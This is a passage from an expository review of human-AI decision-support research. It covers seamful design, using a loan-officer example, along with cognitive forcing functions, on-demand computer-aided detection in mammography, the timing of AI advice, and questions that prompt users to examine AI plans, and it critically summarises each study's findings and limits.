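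The third step is to decide which seams to show. A seam is worth showing if it helps users act on the output in an informed way (actionability), gives them grounds for rejecting it (contestability), or helps them adapt it to a use the designers didn't plan (appropriation). The team can conceal the rest. The chosen seams go on a "Reflection Card", a panel that designers can build into the interface. If too many qualify, the team can rank them, for instance by how many of the three purposes each one serves. Ehsan and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise after release, perhaps every quarter, because nobody can foresee every breakdown.

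### One loan application, from breakdown to screen

Ehsan and colleagues developed their main example with six loan officers who had used automated lending software. In it, Nadia, a senior loan officer, is assessing an application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software recommends rejecting him, and she finds nothing wrong with the factors it lists for the recommendation. But Ahmed has four active loans, and the bank last updated the software in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three. A change in regulations raised the limit to five in 2021.

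In this breakdown, the officer accepts a wrong rejection because the explanation looks sound. A developer asked to cause this on purpose might suggest leaving an old rule in the model and telling nobody. The seam belongs to the last of the six stages, updating the system. The system's designers expected the model's rules to match current policy, but policy changed while the model kept the old rule.

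The seam passes the test for showing because knowing about it lets Nadia send the application for manual review and gives her a reason to offer a manager who asks why she overrode the software. The card might read, "This model applies the 2020 limit of three active loans. Since 2021 the limit has been five." The wording is invented, but it follows the procedure's pattern of expectation and reality. Nadia can compare it with Ahmed's file in seconds.

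A team can correct some limits instead of warning people about them, but other corrections have to wait. Participants in the study of the procedure agreed that a team should repair whatever it can, and saw the list of seams as a ready-made list of repairs. Ehsan and colleagues note, however, that regulation can prevent a team from updating a model immediately, and the officers still have to decide applications in the meantime.

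The case also shows how a warning about a known seam differs from a detector's flag. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 applications, the software makes 50 wrong recommendations, 20 of them because of the old limit. It rejects all 30 applicants who have four or five active loans, ten of them rightly for other reasons. A card shown only for those 30 accompanies a wrong recommendation 67% of the time, compared with 17% for the flags in the analyst's example. But it covers only 20 of the 50 errors, because nobody anticipated what caused the rest.

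### The study with 43 participants

Ehsan and colleagues tried the procedure in a co-design study, in which participants do some of the designing themselves. From 258 people who signed up, they chose 43, including product managers, data scientists, designers, AI researchers and five loan officers. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand. Each took part in a video session of about 65 minutes. Participants watched an introduction to Nadia's case, saw a worked example, and then took the case through the three steps on a shared whiteboard with a researcher guiding them. Finally, they applied the idea to a product from their own field and discussed how well the procedure worked.

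Participants produced 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 belonged to the three stages after the system's release. The breakdown they picked most often, 17 times, was overreliance on the AI and the loss of skills that might follow. The study's materials may partly explain why so many of the revealed seams came after release. Ehsan and colleagues believed that most seams appear in that period, so they gave it half of the stages, and they supplied example seams for every stage.

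Participants said seams gave them "peripheral vision", meaning a view of the data, policies and working practices around a model. They also valued learning what a system cannot do, because otherwise users may not know what to ask about. For example, one suggested that travel agents who knew an airline pricing algorithm was trained on data from before Covid-19 would neither trust its prices blindly nor reject them all. Others saw benefits for the development team. Some enjoyed playing the villain when looking for causes of failure, and some said the plain vocabulary let people without a machine-learning degree contribute as equals.

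Participants also wanted to know how much each seam affected the AI's decisions and what an inexperienced user should do about it. The loan card would be more useful if it also included the instruction "send applicants with four or five loans for manual review".

One participant predicted that showing seams "reduces mindless AI acceptance". The study can't confirm that, because nobody in it used a working AI system or had an error to catch. It also had no comparison group and didn't measure overreliance or underreliance. Most participants build or study AI products, and the researchers favoured applicants who described their work in detail, so the participants were probably more interested in the topic than a typical loan officer. They also gave their opinions of the procedure to the people who had devised it. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative rather than evaluative", which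 seems right. The sessions are good evidence that people can learn to find seams in about an hour with guidance, but they provide very little evidence about whether users who see those seams make better decisions.

### A similar patient with a different diagnosis

A team can write the loan card only if someone knows that the rule is out of date. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) makes a proposal that doesn't require such specific knowledge. In its example, a doctor uses software that predicts a diagnosis from data such as a patient's symptoms, age and family history. The software would also show the doctor cases with similar inputs but a different diagnosis.

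Kaur and colleagues build on organisational theorist Karl Weick's work on sensemaking, the process by which people interpret confusing events. Weick held that people generally stop looking for an explanation once they have one plausible enough to let them carry on. Kaur and colleagues infer that someone with a plausible explanation of an AI output has little inclination to look for a more accurate one. A bar chart of the most important symptoms gives the doctor a plausible explanation, but that explanation becomes less satisfying when the doctor sees a second patient who has nearly the same bar chart and a different disease.

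It also suggests where to look, because if two patients have almost the same recorded data but different diseases, the difference may lie in something the software doesn't record. Kaur and colleagues mention symptoms that fluctuate, or a nurse's observation that visiting relatives have symptoms too. The seam is the assumption that the recorded data are enough to determine the diagnosis.

The contrasting case could mislead a doctor who doesn't know how common such cases are. If 97 of 100 similar patients had the predicted disease, and the screen shows one patient who had it and one who didn't, the two diagnoses look equally likely. Displaying the count would help. Kaur and colleagues offer the idea as a design guideline drawn from theory and did not test whether it changes diagnoses. They make similar suggestions, such as having every member of the care team review the diagnosis alone before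 discussing it, which adds work but no information about the software.

### How a seam differs from a delay

A seam need not add much friction. If Nadia's software made her wait thirty seconds before confirming a rejection, she could reread the list of factors but would again find nothing wrong, because the list accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation. She lacks a fact from outside the model, and waiting would not provide it.

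The cost-benefit rule for checking leads to the same conclusion. With the analyst's figures, checking isn't worthwhile at the 5% error rate across all the loan applications. For the 30 applicants with four or five loans, two thirds of the recommendations are wrong, so a check saves about 20 points and takes 2. The card makes checking worthwhile for those applicants. It also gives the reason for the likely error, so Nadia should catch more than the 60% of errors assumed for the analyst. A delay changes neither the chance of an error nor her chance of recognising one, unless she uses the time to look for evidence elsewhere.

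The distinction is less sharp in practice, since a surprising fact can itself make people stop and think. Ehsan and Riedl argue in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) that knowing about a system's imperfections can add useful "cognitive friction". A prompt can also be useful without containing specific information. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a plain reminder to verify the advice improved reliance on the law-school questions. But a reminder only prompts people to look more closely, and Nadia would not find the 2021 limit however closely she looked at her screen.

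### Interruption, standing display or request

Ehsan and colleagues' procedure determines which seams to show, but not when to show them or who starts the exchange, so the same card could reach Nadia in several ways.

| Delivery | What happens on Nadia's screen | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The card opens as she is about to confirm Ahmed's rejection | After many irrelevant cards, she closes it unread |
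| Standing display | A line beside every recommendation gives the model's loan limit and the current one | She stops noticing it |
| On request | A "known limits" button opens the card | She sees nothing wrong, so she never presses it |

Much of the early work favoured the last two. The phone's signal bars are a standing display, while its owner has to switch on the cell display. In *Seamful Ubiquity*, MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues describe a tool that people can use or adapt "when one wants to". This works well for a patchy network because people soon notice a lost connection and look for the reason. Nadia gets no such signal when a rejection is wrong, so a card she has to request will probably help her less than the cell display helps the phone's owner.

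Interruptions suit a seam with a clear trigger. The loan card is relevant only to applicants with four or five active loans, which the software can count. If the card appeared on all 1,000 applications, 2% of them would contain an error it describes. A seam such as "trained on North American data" has no such trigger, because it affects every patient in a South Asian hospital to some unknown degree. Interrupting doctors with it for each patient would mostly teach them to dismiss it, so a permanent display or a briefing before they start using the system seems more sensible.

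Interruptions may also affect how well people understand what they read. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the emotion an interruption causes changes what people take from an explanation. An officer who is annoyed by the card may read it as one more obstacle to finishing the application. Whichever delivery the designers choose, they also have to decide whether she can close the card without responding or must record a reason before she confirms the rejection.

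### No direct test of error detection

None of the works on seamful design described here tested whether people catch more AI errors when they can see the seams. The controlled study by Lincroft and colleagues comes closest, though it measured a different outcome. Their tool, PatchLens, exposes some of the process behind a language model's reply. Users can see which words were most likely at each stage of processing, and can move part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. In one demonstration, moving a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

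Sixty-one people without expertise in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool. The comparison of their scores on a knowledge test afterwards was inconclusive. PatchLens users reported lower mental demand and experimented more, with 21 of 32 writing their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. No participant had to find a wrong answer, so even a clear gain in knowledge would not have shown whether people who understand a model better are also better at catching its mistakes.

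Researchers have tested some related designs, such as partial explanations and highlighting doubtful text, but the results may not apply to seams. Highlighting often relies on the model's uncertainty. The lending software could assign full confidence to its conclusion that Ahmed has too many loans, in which case nothing on the screen would be highlighted.

Researchers could test Nadia's case by randomly assigning loan officers to an ordinary screen, a thirty-second delay, the card, or both the delay and the card. The applications would need to include wrong rejections caused by the old limit, errors with unrelated causes, and applicants with four loans whom the bank should reject anyway. Officers who override every rejection that comes with a card would do well on the first group and badly on the last. Researchers could use the errors with unrelated causes to test whether the card makes officers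 more careful in general, or less careful when it doesn't appear.

### Overload, false confidence and the case for concealment

Giving users more information can lead them to read less. Eiband and colleagues cite a finding that users of everyday software tended to think explanations weren't worth the effort of reading. Users would probably think the same of a card that listed fifteen seams.

Proponents of seamful design reply that the method includes concealing some seams. Participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study said that the filtering step prevented "seam bloat" because each seam needed a justification to go on the card. The filter removed 38 of the 85 seams, leaving 47 to reveal. But that is only about one for each of the 43 participants, after a session of roughly an hour on a single case. A bank that examined every breakdown in its lending software would have many more candidates,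 and the study doesn't show that the filter would keep the card short.

Disclosure can also increase unearned trust in a system. Ehsan and Riedl's 2021 paper describes a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each possible action was. The researchers had included these in good faith as a form of transparency. Participants with a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of logical thinking, and rated this robot as more intelligent although they found it the hardest to understand. Participants without that background thought it must be intelligent because they couldn't follow it. The study shows that honest information can mislead people, but it measured their impressions of the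 robots, not whether they accepted errors.

Ehsan and Riedl recommend seamful explanations as a remedy, because they reveal what helps people understand the system and hide what distracts them. They suggest "what if" scenarios that show how a decision would change under other conditions. The loan card avoids the robot's problem because it states a limitation in words that Nadia can compare with Ahmed's file. A card that read "policy alignment: 0.83" might well have the same problem as the robot.

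Concealing seams is risky because someone has to choose what to hide. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, reviewed 27 articles and included seamless design among the potentially harmful patterns, because effortless interfaces encourage impulsive use. They also describe "selective highlighting", in which an interface emphasises some parts of an explanation and so draws attention away from evidence of unethical behaviour. A company could do this with seams by admitting to small limitations and leaving out the embarrassing ones. Participants in the 43-person study noted that a product team's market plans may clash with the ethics team's aims. They recommended agreeing on goals before deciding which seams to show, but this helps only if the company wants its users to find the faults.

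Even a card with accurate information could make people careless about the cases where it doesn't appear. In the lending example, 30 of the 970 applications without a card still have wrong recommendations. That is about 3%, compared with 5% overall, so Nadia can reasonably trust those recommendations slightly more. If she takes the missing card to mean that the bank has checked the case, she will accept all 30 errors.

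## Laboratory experiments that vary when AI advice appears

Lending software can show its recommendation as soon as a loan officer opens an application, after she has recorded her own view, or only when she asks for it. Researchers have compared arrangements like these in the laboratory by giving people the same advice at different times and planting errors in some of it. Because they assign people to the arrangements at random, they can attribute a difference in how many errors people accept to the arrangement, but they can attribute it to timing alone only if nothing else changed.

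### The nutrition experiment

Much of this work follows the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who wanted to break the habit, described by dual-process theory, of accepting advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to cut the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. Participants chose one ingredient to remove and another to replace it, each from a list of about ten. Guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

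A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing the one with the second most, which had few. For a hypothetical plate of rice, chicken and green beans, it might miss the rice and recommend replacing the beans. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see which one it had missed.

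Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, along with four possible replacements and estimates of how each would change the carbohydrates and flavour. Others saw the same screen plus the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. Three more designs were cognitive forcing functions. In the on-demand design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the "update" design, they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind. In the "wait" design, they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. A final condition had no AI.

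Buçinca and colleagues classed the on-demand button as a light form of cognitive forcing, meaning that it was supposed to make people think more. They expected people who asked for an explanation to read it more carefully than people who were shown one automatically.

Each participant used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three questions in each set of twelve. The table gives averages for the 199 people in the analysis.

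| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
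| Made both choices correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing functions cut overreliance from 64% to 48% for the choice of which ingredient to remove. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. Even with the forcing functions, participants who saw bad advice spotted the right ingredient much less often than people with no AI, who spotted it in about half of the same meals. People without AI did slightly better on these meals than on the full set, so the meals weren't unusually hard, and participants who saw the bad advice did worse mainly because of it.

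The forcing functions raised accuracy when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, so they must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Out of 100 decisions, the averages imply about five more correct choices among the 25 with bad advice and about four fewer among the 75 with good advice. If a correct choice on those 75 counts as accepting the advice, d', a measure of how well participants told good advice from bad, rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Both values are low and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that participants became somewhat more discerning as well as warier.

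The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because only about 44 people used each design and each person saw only three errors. They could also work for different reasons. With the on-demand design, overreliance may fall because people who never click the button don't see the bad advice. In the update and wait designs, everyone sees the advice, so overreliance can fall only if people reject it.

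All the designs probably performed better in this experiment than they would in a workplace, which can't exclude its least attentive users. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, which is sensible for an experiment.

### Ratings and need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. They did not find the task harder.

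Most of the support for the claim that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective comes from correlations. People who trusted the AI more, and who liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. The same pattern would appear if trusting people accept more advice, good and bad, whichever design they have, so the correlations don't establish the claim.

The researchers also split participants at the median of a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. For the choice of what to remove, the forcing functions cut overreliance among high scorers from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, high scorers also got more whole decisions right with the forcing functions (11%, up from 2%), while the low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% could be due to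 chance.

This is the basis for the claim that forcing functions mainly help people who already like to think, which seems plausible but overstated. When the AI was wrong, the low scorers' accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove rose from 9% to 26%, nearly as much as the high scorers' rise from 8% to 29%. A change that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The low scorers also started with lower overreliance, which on its own would make them look more careful, but this was partly because they more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested.

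The high scorers' trust also fell, from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating fell among the low scorers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, because they would benefit from them and not mind them.

### Choosing the assistance for each person and case

Forcing everyone to think about every decision wastes effort when the AI is right. The 2021 paper proposed using forcing functions only where they were likely to change the outcome. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) later built a system to do this, described in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each question, the software chose among four types of assistance, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice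 on request.

To train the software, they first gave 142 people a series of exercise-prescription problems with the type of assistance chosen at random. They then applied Q-learning, a method that estimates how good each action is in each situation:

value of an action = reward now + expected value of the best choices afterwards

Each situation included the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, and the actions were the four types of assistance. One version of the software was rewarded for correct decisions, and another for how well people answered questions afterwards, as a measure of what they had learned. The method is "offline" because the software learns from recorded sessions instead of experimenting on new users.

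In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than the fixed designs and the version trained for learning. It helped people both high and low in need for cognition. The version trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy version did only in the first experiment, and only those low in need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak signal, since the software gets feedback on accuracy after every decision but on learning only at the end. They also think that none of the available types of assistance reliably teaches people much.

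Users can make more accurate decisions without scrutinizing the AI's answers more closely. Software that hides the AI's answer whenever the AI is uncertain will prevent many errors, because users never see the wrong answers it hides. That may be a very good design, but the software is doing the filtering, and users may be no better at spotting mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

The recorded sessions also showed that people low in need for cognition rarely requested advice when it was on demand. For them, having the button is much like having no AI. They avoid its errors but also miss its correct answers, which could leave them worse off if the AI is usually right. This low use also complicates the 2021 result, since a button that people seldom press can lower overreliance without making anyone examine an explanation.

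### Computer marks on mammograms

Radiologists had compared prompts with on-demand advice years earlier, using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. CAD systems normally show these marks as prompts, in case the radiologist has overlooked something. But they also mark many harmless areas, and users learn to dismiss them. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that CAD helped radiologists make fewer errors on mammograms, even though they ignored more than two thirds of its prompts.

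In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), a group in the Netherlands, built a workstation that hid the software's marks until readers asked for them. Readers could probe any spot on a mammogram. If the software had found something there, the workstation showed the finding with a rating of how likely it was to be malignant. Otherwise it showed nothing.

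AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* (2012) describes a study in which Rianne Hupse and colleagues compared on-demand computer-aided detection (CAD) with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with each type of CAD. They found 84% of the cancers with prompts and 91% with on-demand marks. On a measure that also penalises false alarms, they scored 0.57 without CAD and 0.62 with on-demand marks, while prompts made no difference.

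Hupse and colleagues think that radiologists often miss masses because they see them and judge them harmless. A prompt that marks a location does little for a reader who has already looked there, but a high malignancy rating gives her a reason to reconsider a spot she has dismissed. Readers also queried the software about few places, so they saw fewer of its false alarms. Their own doubt was a better guide to where to check than the software's automatic flags, or at least a more tolerable one.

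The comparison still can't establish that asking for marks is better than receiving them unasked. Only the on-demand marks came with a malignancy rating, and prompts with a rating might have done as well. The timing also differed, since readers in the prompted sessions recorded their findings before they switched the prompts on, then recorded them again. Prompts are meant to catch cancers that the reader never notices. On-demand marks can't help with these, because she won't probe a spot that doesn't interest her.

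### Whether the person or the AI judges first

In the prompted sessions, readers had to return to readings they had already finished. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether experts do that willingly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs a pet healthcare business, examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray. The others first recorded a provisional diagnosis, then clicked to reveal the estimates and could revise their answers. The second group followed the update design from the nutrition experiment, but as specialists doing a version of their normal job.

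Radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their provisional diagnosis when it disagreed. In signal detection terms, they appear to have shifted their cutoff for accepting the AI's answers, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. There is little sign that they became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on average, so agreeing with it less was not obviously an improvement. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also followed its mistakes.

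Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, an effect that overreliance rates don't measure. Disagreement with a competent AI is a good reason to seek another opinion, but someone who has just recorded an answer may assume the AI is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues compare late advice to an interruption because the user has to return to a completed analysis and reconsider it. They cite evidence that people find it difficult to reverse a decision and regret it more afterwards, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

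Diagnosing before seeing the AI's output took the radiologists no additional time, which surprised the researchers, but those who did so rated the AI as less useful. Seeing the AI first had little influence on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the animal. The cost-benefit account would predict this, since Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check more when an error would do more harm. The result may also mean that experts have less need for a forced first answer when a mistake would be more serious.

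Earlier experiments on whether people should answer before seeing AI advice had mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues' review. One found slightly better predictions when people answered first, and another found no difference. Those participants were not experts, and the veterinary study divided only 19 people between its two arrangements, so the evidence is inconclusive. It best supports the conclusion that people who answer first stay closer to their own answer. This helps when they are good at the task and the AI's mistakes differ from theirs. Deciding before seeing the recommendation would help Nadia if she knew the current loan limit, but if she had never heard of the change, her first answer would probably contain the same mistake as the software's.

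*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a more recent experiment in computational pathology, also found an effect of seeing AI advice. People shifted their judgements towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and time pressure strengthened the shift.

### Early and late access to a chatbot

Time pressure also changed the results in an experiment on longer work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city council members. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and was offering to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a government brochure and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

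Some participants had a chatbot for the first third of the session, some throughout, some for the last third and some not at all. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had all seven documents loaded. Half of the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. Participants always started the exchange by typing a question, so the experiment varied when they were allowed to ask. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for invented information, repetition and writing errors.

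| | Early | Throughout | Late | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Source trustworthiness judged correctly, 30 minutes | 38% | 34% | 39% | 44% |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late. With 30 minutes the order reversed, although no single pair of groups differed significantly in essay score. There is firmer evidence that the effect of access depended on the time available. An extra 20 minutes raised the score by 3.9 points for people with late access, 3.0 for people with no access, and 1.2 for people with access throughout. People with early access gained very little.

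People with early access had just as much time alone as people with late access, so the amount of independent work can't explain the difference. The early-access group seem to have adopted the chatbot's framing and kept it. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout saw more valid arguments in its replies than those with late access (an average of 6.7 versus 3.7), but used fewer in their essays (4.4 versus 5.3).

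Late access also made essays less one-sided than no access did, without reducing the number of arguments. Eight people whose finished drafts contained only arguments against the company's offer added about two in its favour after consulting the chatbot. These results are more encouraging about late advice than those of the veterinary study, perhaps because adding an argument to an essay is easier than admitting that a diagnosis was wrong.

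Zhi and colleagues did not measure whether people catch the chatbot's mistakes, and there may have been few to catch, since they found no case of it misrepresenting a document in their testing. But after 30 minutes, people with constant access remembered significantly fewer documents than people without the chatbot, and were worse at judging which sources to trust. They would therefore probably have been less able to notice if the chatbot had misquoted the leaked cost estimate, though this is an inference that needs a test with planted misquotations.

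### A help button, an idle timer and a fast tool

Unlike the mammography study, the Rush Hour experiment by Luo and colleagues gave people the same help whether they pressed a button for it or an idle timer triggered it. The two groups also received similar amounts of help and performed about equally well, but the timer group rated the AI more highly.

It is uncertain whether people preferred the timer to the button. Of the 66 participants, 22 had no AI, so the comparison includes only 44 people. On a seven-point scale, those with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 on average, against 4.1 for those with the button, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how much progress they had made. The button or timer could have affected both of these, so adjusting for them may introduce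 bias. Ratings of the AI's competence did not differ significantly even after adjustment.

The solver never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure scrutiny, but some participants distrusted it anyway because they couldn't see where its moves were leading. A few in each group thought the moves were random or pointless, and one suspected the solver of choosing "incorrect moves on purpose". Neither the button nor the timer would have helped them tell a good move from a bad one, and several asked for explanations.

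Participants' preferences also differed with how they approached the task. Among those without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would prefer help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help triggered by failed attempts. This suggests that people who monitor their own progress want to decide when to ask, and that some of those who don't would like the software to detect when they need help.

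Users of an on-demand tool also have to judge whether asking is worthwhile. Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues studied this in *To Use or Not to Use* (2025), where 508 people coloured in a grid of numbered squares to reproduce a picture. They could fill in the squares by hand or call a tool that did it after a delay and with some mistakes. The wrong colours were noticeable but not obvious, and participants had to correct all of them before finishing.

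People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or both slow and inaccurate. They tended to avoid it when its speed and accuracy were moderate, even where it would have saved time. They overused it when it was good in one respect and poor in the other, such as when it was fast but made many mistakes. Suppose colouring a picture by hand takes 80 seconds, and the tool takes 2 seconds but leaves 30 errors that each take 3 seconds to find and fix. Using the tool then takes 92 seconds in total, 12 more than colouring by hand. The user sees the tool's speed immediately, but the correction time adds up gradually as they fix each square.

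Qiao and colleagues call this overreliance, meaning that people lose time by using the tool. Nobody could submit a wrong picture, so the study couldn't measure whether people accept the tool's errors. It does suggest that when on-demand designs show an answer immediately after a click, people may ask for it even if checking and repairing it would take longer than doing the work themselves. The 30-second wait in the nutrition experiment might discourage that, but impatient people might also skip a tool that would have helped them.

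### Long use, expert work and long texts

Participants in the nutrition experiment took about 15 minutes, too little time to form habits around the on-demand button. With daily use, people may learn to press it before looking at the question, which would make the design no different from showing the advice at once. They could equally learn when the AI tends to fail and ask more selectively. A single session can't show which would happen. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) discusses how to design experiments on repeated use, where advice may affect a person's tenth decision differently from their first.

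Testing experts raises a different difficulty, because the right answer is often uncertain. In the veterinary study, a finding counted as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which those radiologists disagreed. Some of the AI readings counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people wrongly went along with the AI in 15.6% of all trials when scored against the dataset's original labels, 11.4% after the researchers dropped 23 ambiguous images, and 7.8% when the remaining 27 were scored against an independent radiologist standard.

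Those percentages count all trials, including those where the AI was right. If the rest of the AI's errors were the trials in which people rightly doubted it, participants accepted about 52% of its errors by the original labels and 35% by the independent standard. A design that appeared to cut overreliance by that much would be considered a success in most of these experiments, but here only the images and the answer key had changed. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are safer because both groups are scored with the same key, but if the key has many mistakes, participants can still be scored as right for rejecting correct advice.

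Experts' decisions also have consequences that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Most of the nutrition participants earned $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, and their answers did not affect what anyone ate. The veterinary radiologists treated critical findings differently from minor ones even though the animals' examinations were long over, so an experiment without real stakes probably misjudges how experts behave when the stakes are real. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues for more realistic evaluations of AI that supports clinical decisions.

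These designs are hard to apply to long texts. Nadia can decide on an application before she sees the software's recommendation, because her answer is a yes or a no. An analyst who had to summarize a forty-page report herself before seeing the AI's summary would have no use for the AI's. She could instead take a few minutes to write down the two or three figures she expected to matter and compare them with the summary afterwards. That might catch a wrong number among those figures, but she would check the other sentences only if she happened to doubt them while reading.

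## Laboratory experiments in which the system questions the user

The timing experiments mostly gave people the same advice at different moments. In other experiments, the system gave the user something to respond to, such as a question about the AI's output, a short argument against it, or a request for reasons.

The idea comes largely from teaching. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes Salomon's work on computer-assisted learning, in which students regularly had to answer critical questions about their reading, such as what picture they had formed from the text. Their comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted. The paper also cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues, who found that people were better at judging whether a claim was logical when the AI phrased its explanations as questions.

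Asking the policy analyst which year a figure is from would work this way, because she has to look at the page to answer. But she could say yes to "Are you sure about this summary?" without reading anything.

### One AI plan with and without a question

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking users questions about an AI system's plans. Many AI tools now show users a plan, which lists the proposed steps, along with the finished work. A plan should help users see whether the system has interpreted the task correctly, but users can accept a bad plan as easily as a bad answer.

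In one task, participants played a researcher reporting to a product team on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviews were complaints, including that notes took hours to appear on other devices and that recurring reminders vanished on Android phones. The fifth step in the AI's six-step plan was to "emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". The draft followed the plan and described a largely positive experience with a few minor problems.

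What happened next depended on the participant's condition.

| Condition | What participants did before their final verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither question | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | Chose at least one step and said what the AI was assuming. For step five, the options were "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important", "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive", or their own answer |
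| What-if | Picked the most critical step, then wrote what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

Both questions are interruptive and block users until they respond. Neither has a right answer. Participants could get past the what-if question by typing "No impact", and those given the assumptions question could pick a harmless step and never see the options for step five.

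### The experiment with 214 people

Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people online, most of them in the UK. In sessions of about an hour, each person did five writing tasks: a short library notice as a warm-up, the app reviews, a persuasive essay about importing prescription drugs, a summary of council minutes and a news brief. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones.

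Three of the plans contained a planted error, which the draft then repeated. The plan for the app reviews had the one-sided fifth step. The plan for the council minutes left out follow-up actions, although the task required them. The plan for the news brief included irrelevant steps.

Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, answered the questions for their condition, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers compared the feedback with the list of planted errors to measure overreliance on the three faulty drafts and underreliance on the other two. This let them measure whether participants caught errors as well as whether they changed their ratings.

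In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the group that got the assumptions question had the lowest overreliance, the lowest underreliance and the most accurate feedback. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, this group was significantly better only than the what-if group, with less overreliance (p = 0.008) and higher accuracy (p = 0.04). No group differed significantly from the control on any of the three measures. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance.

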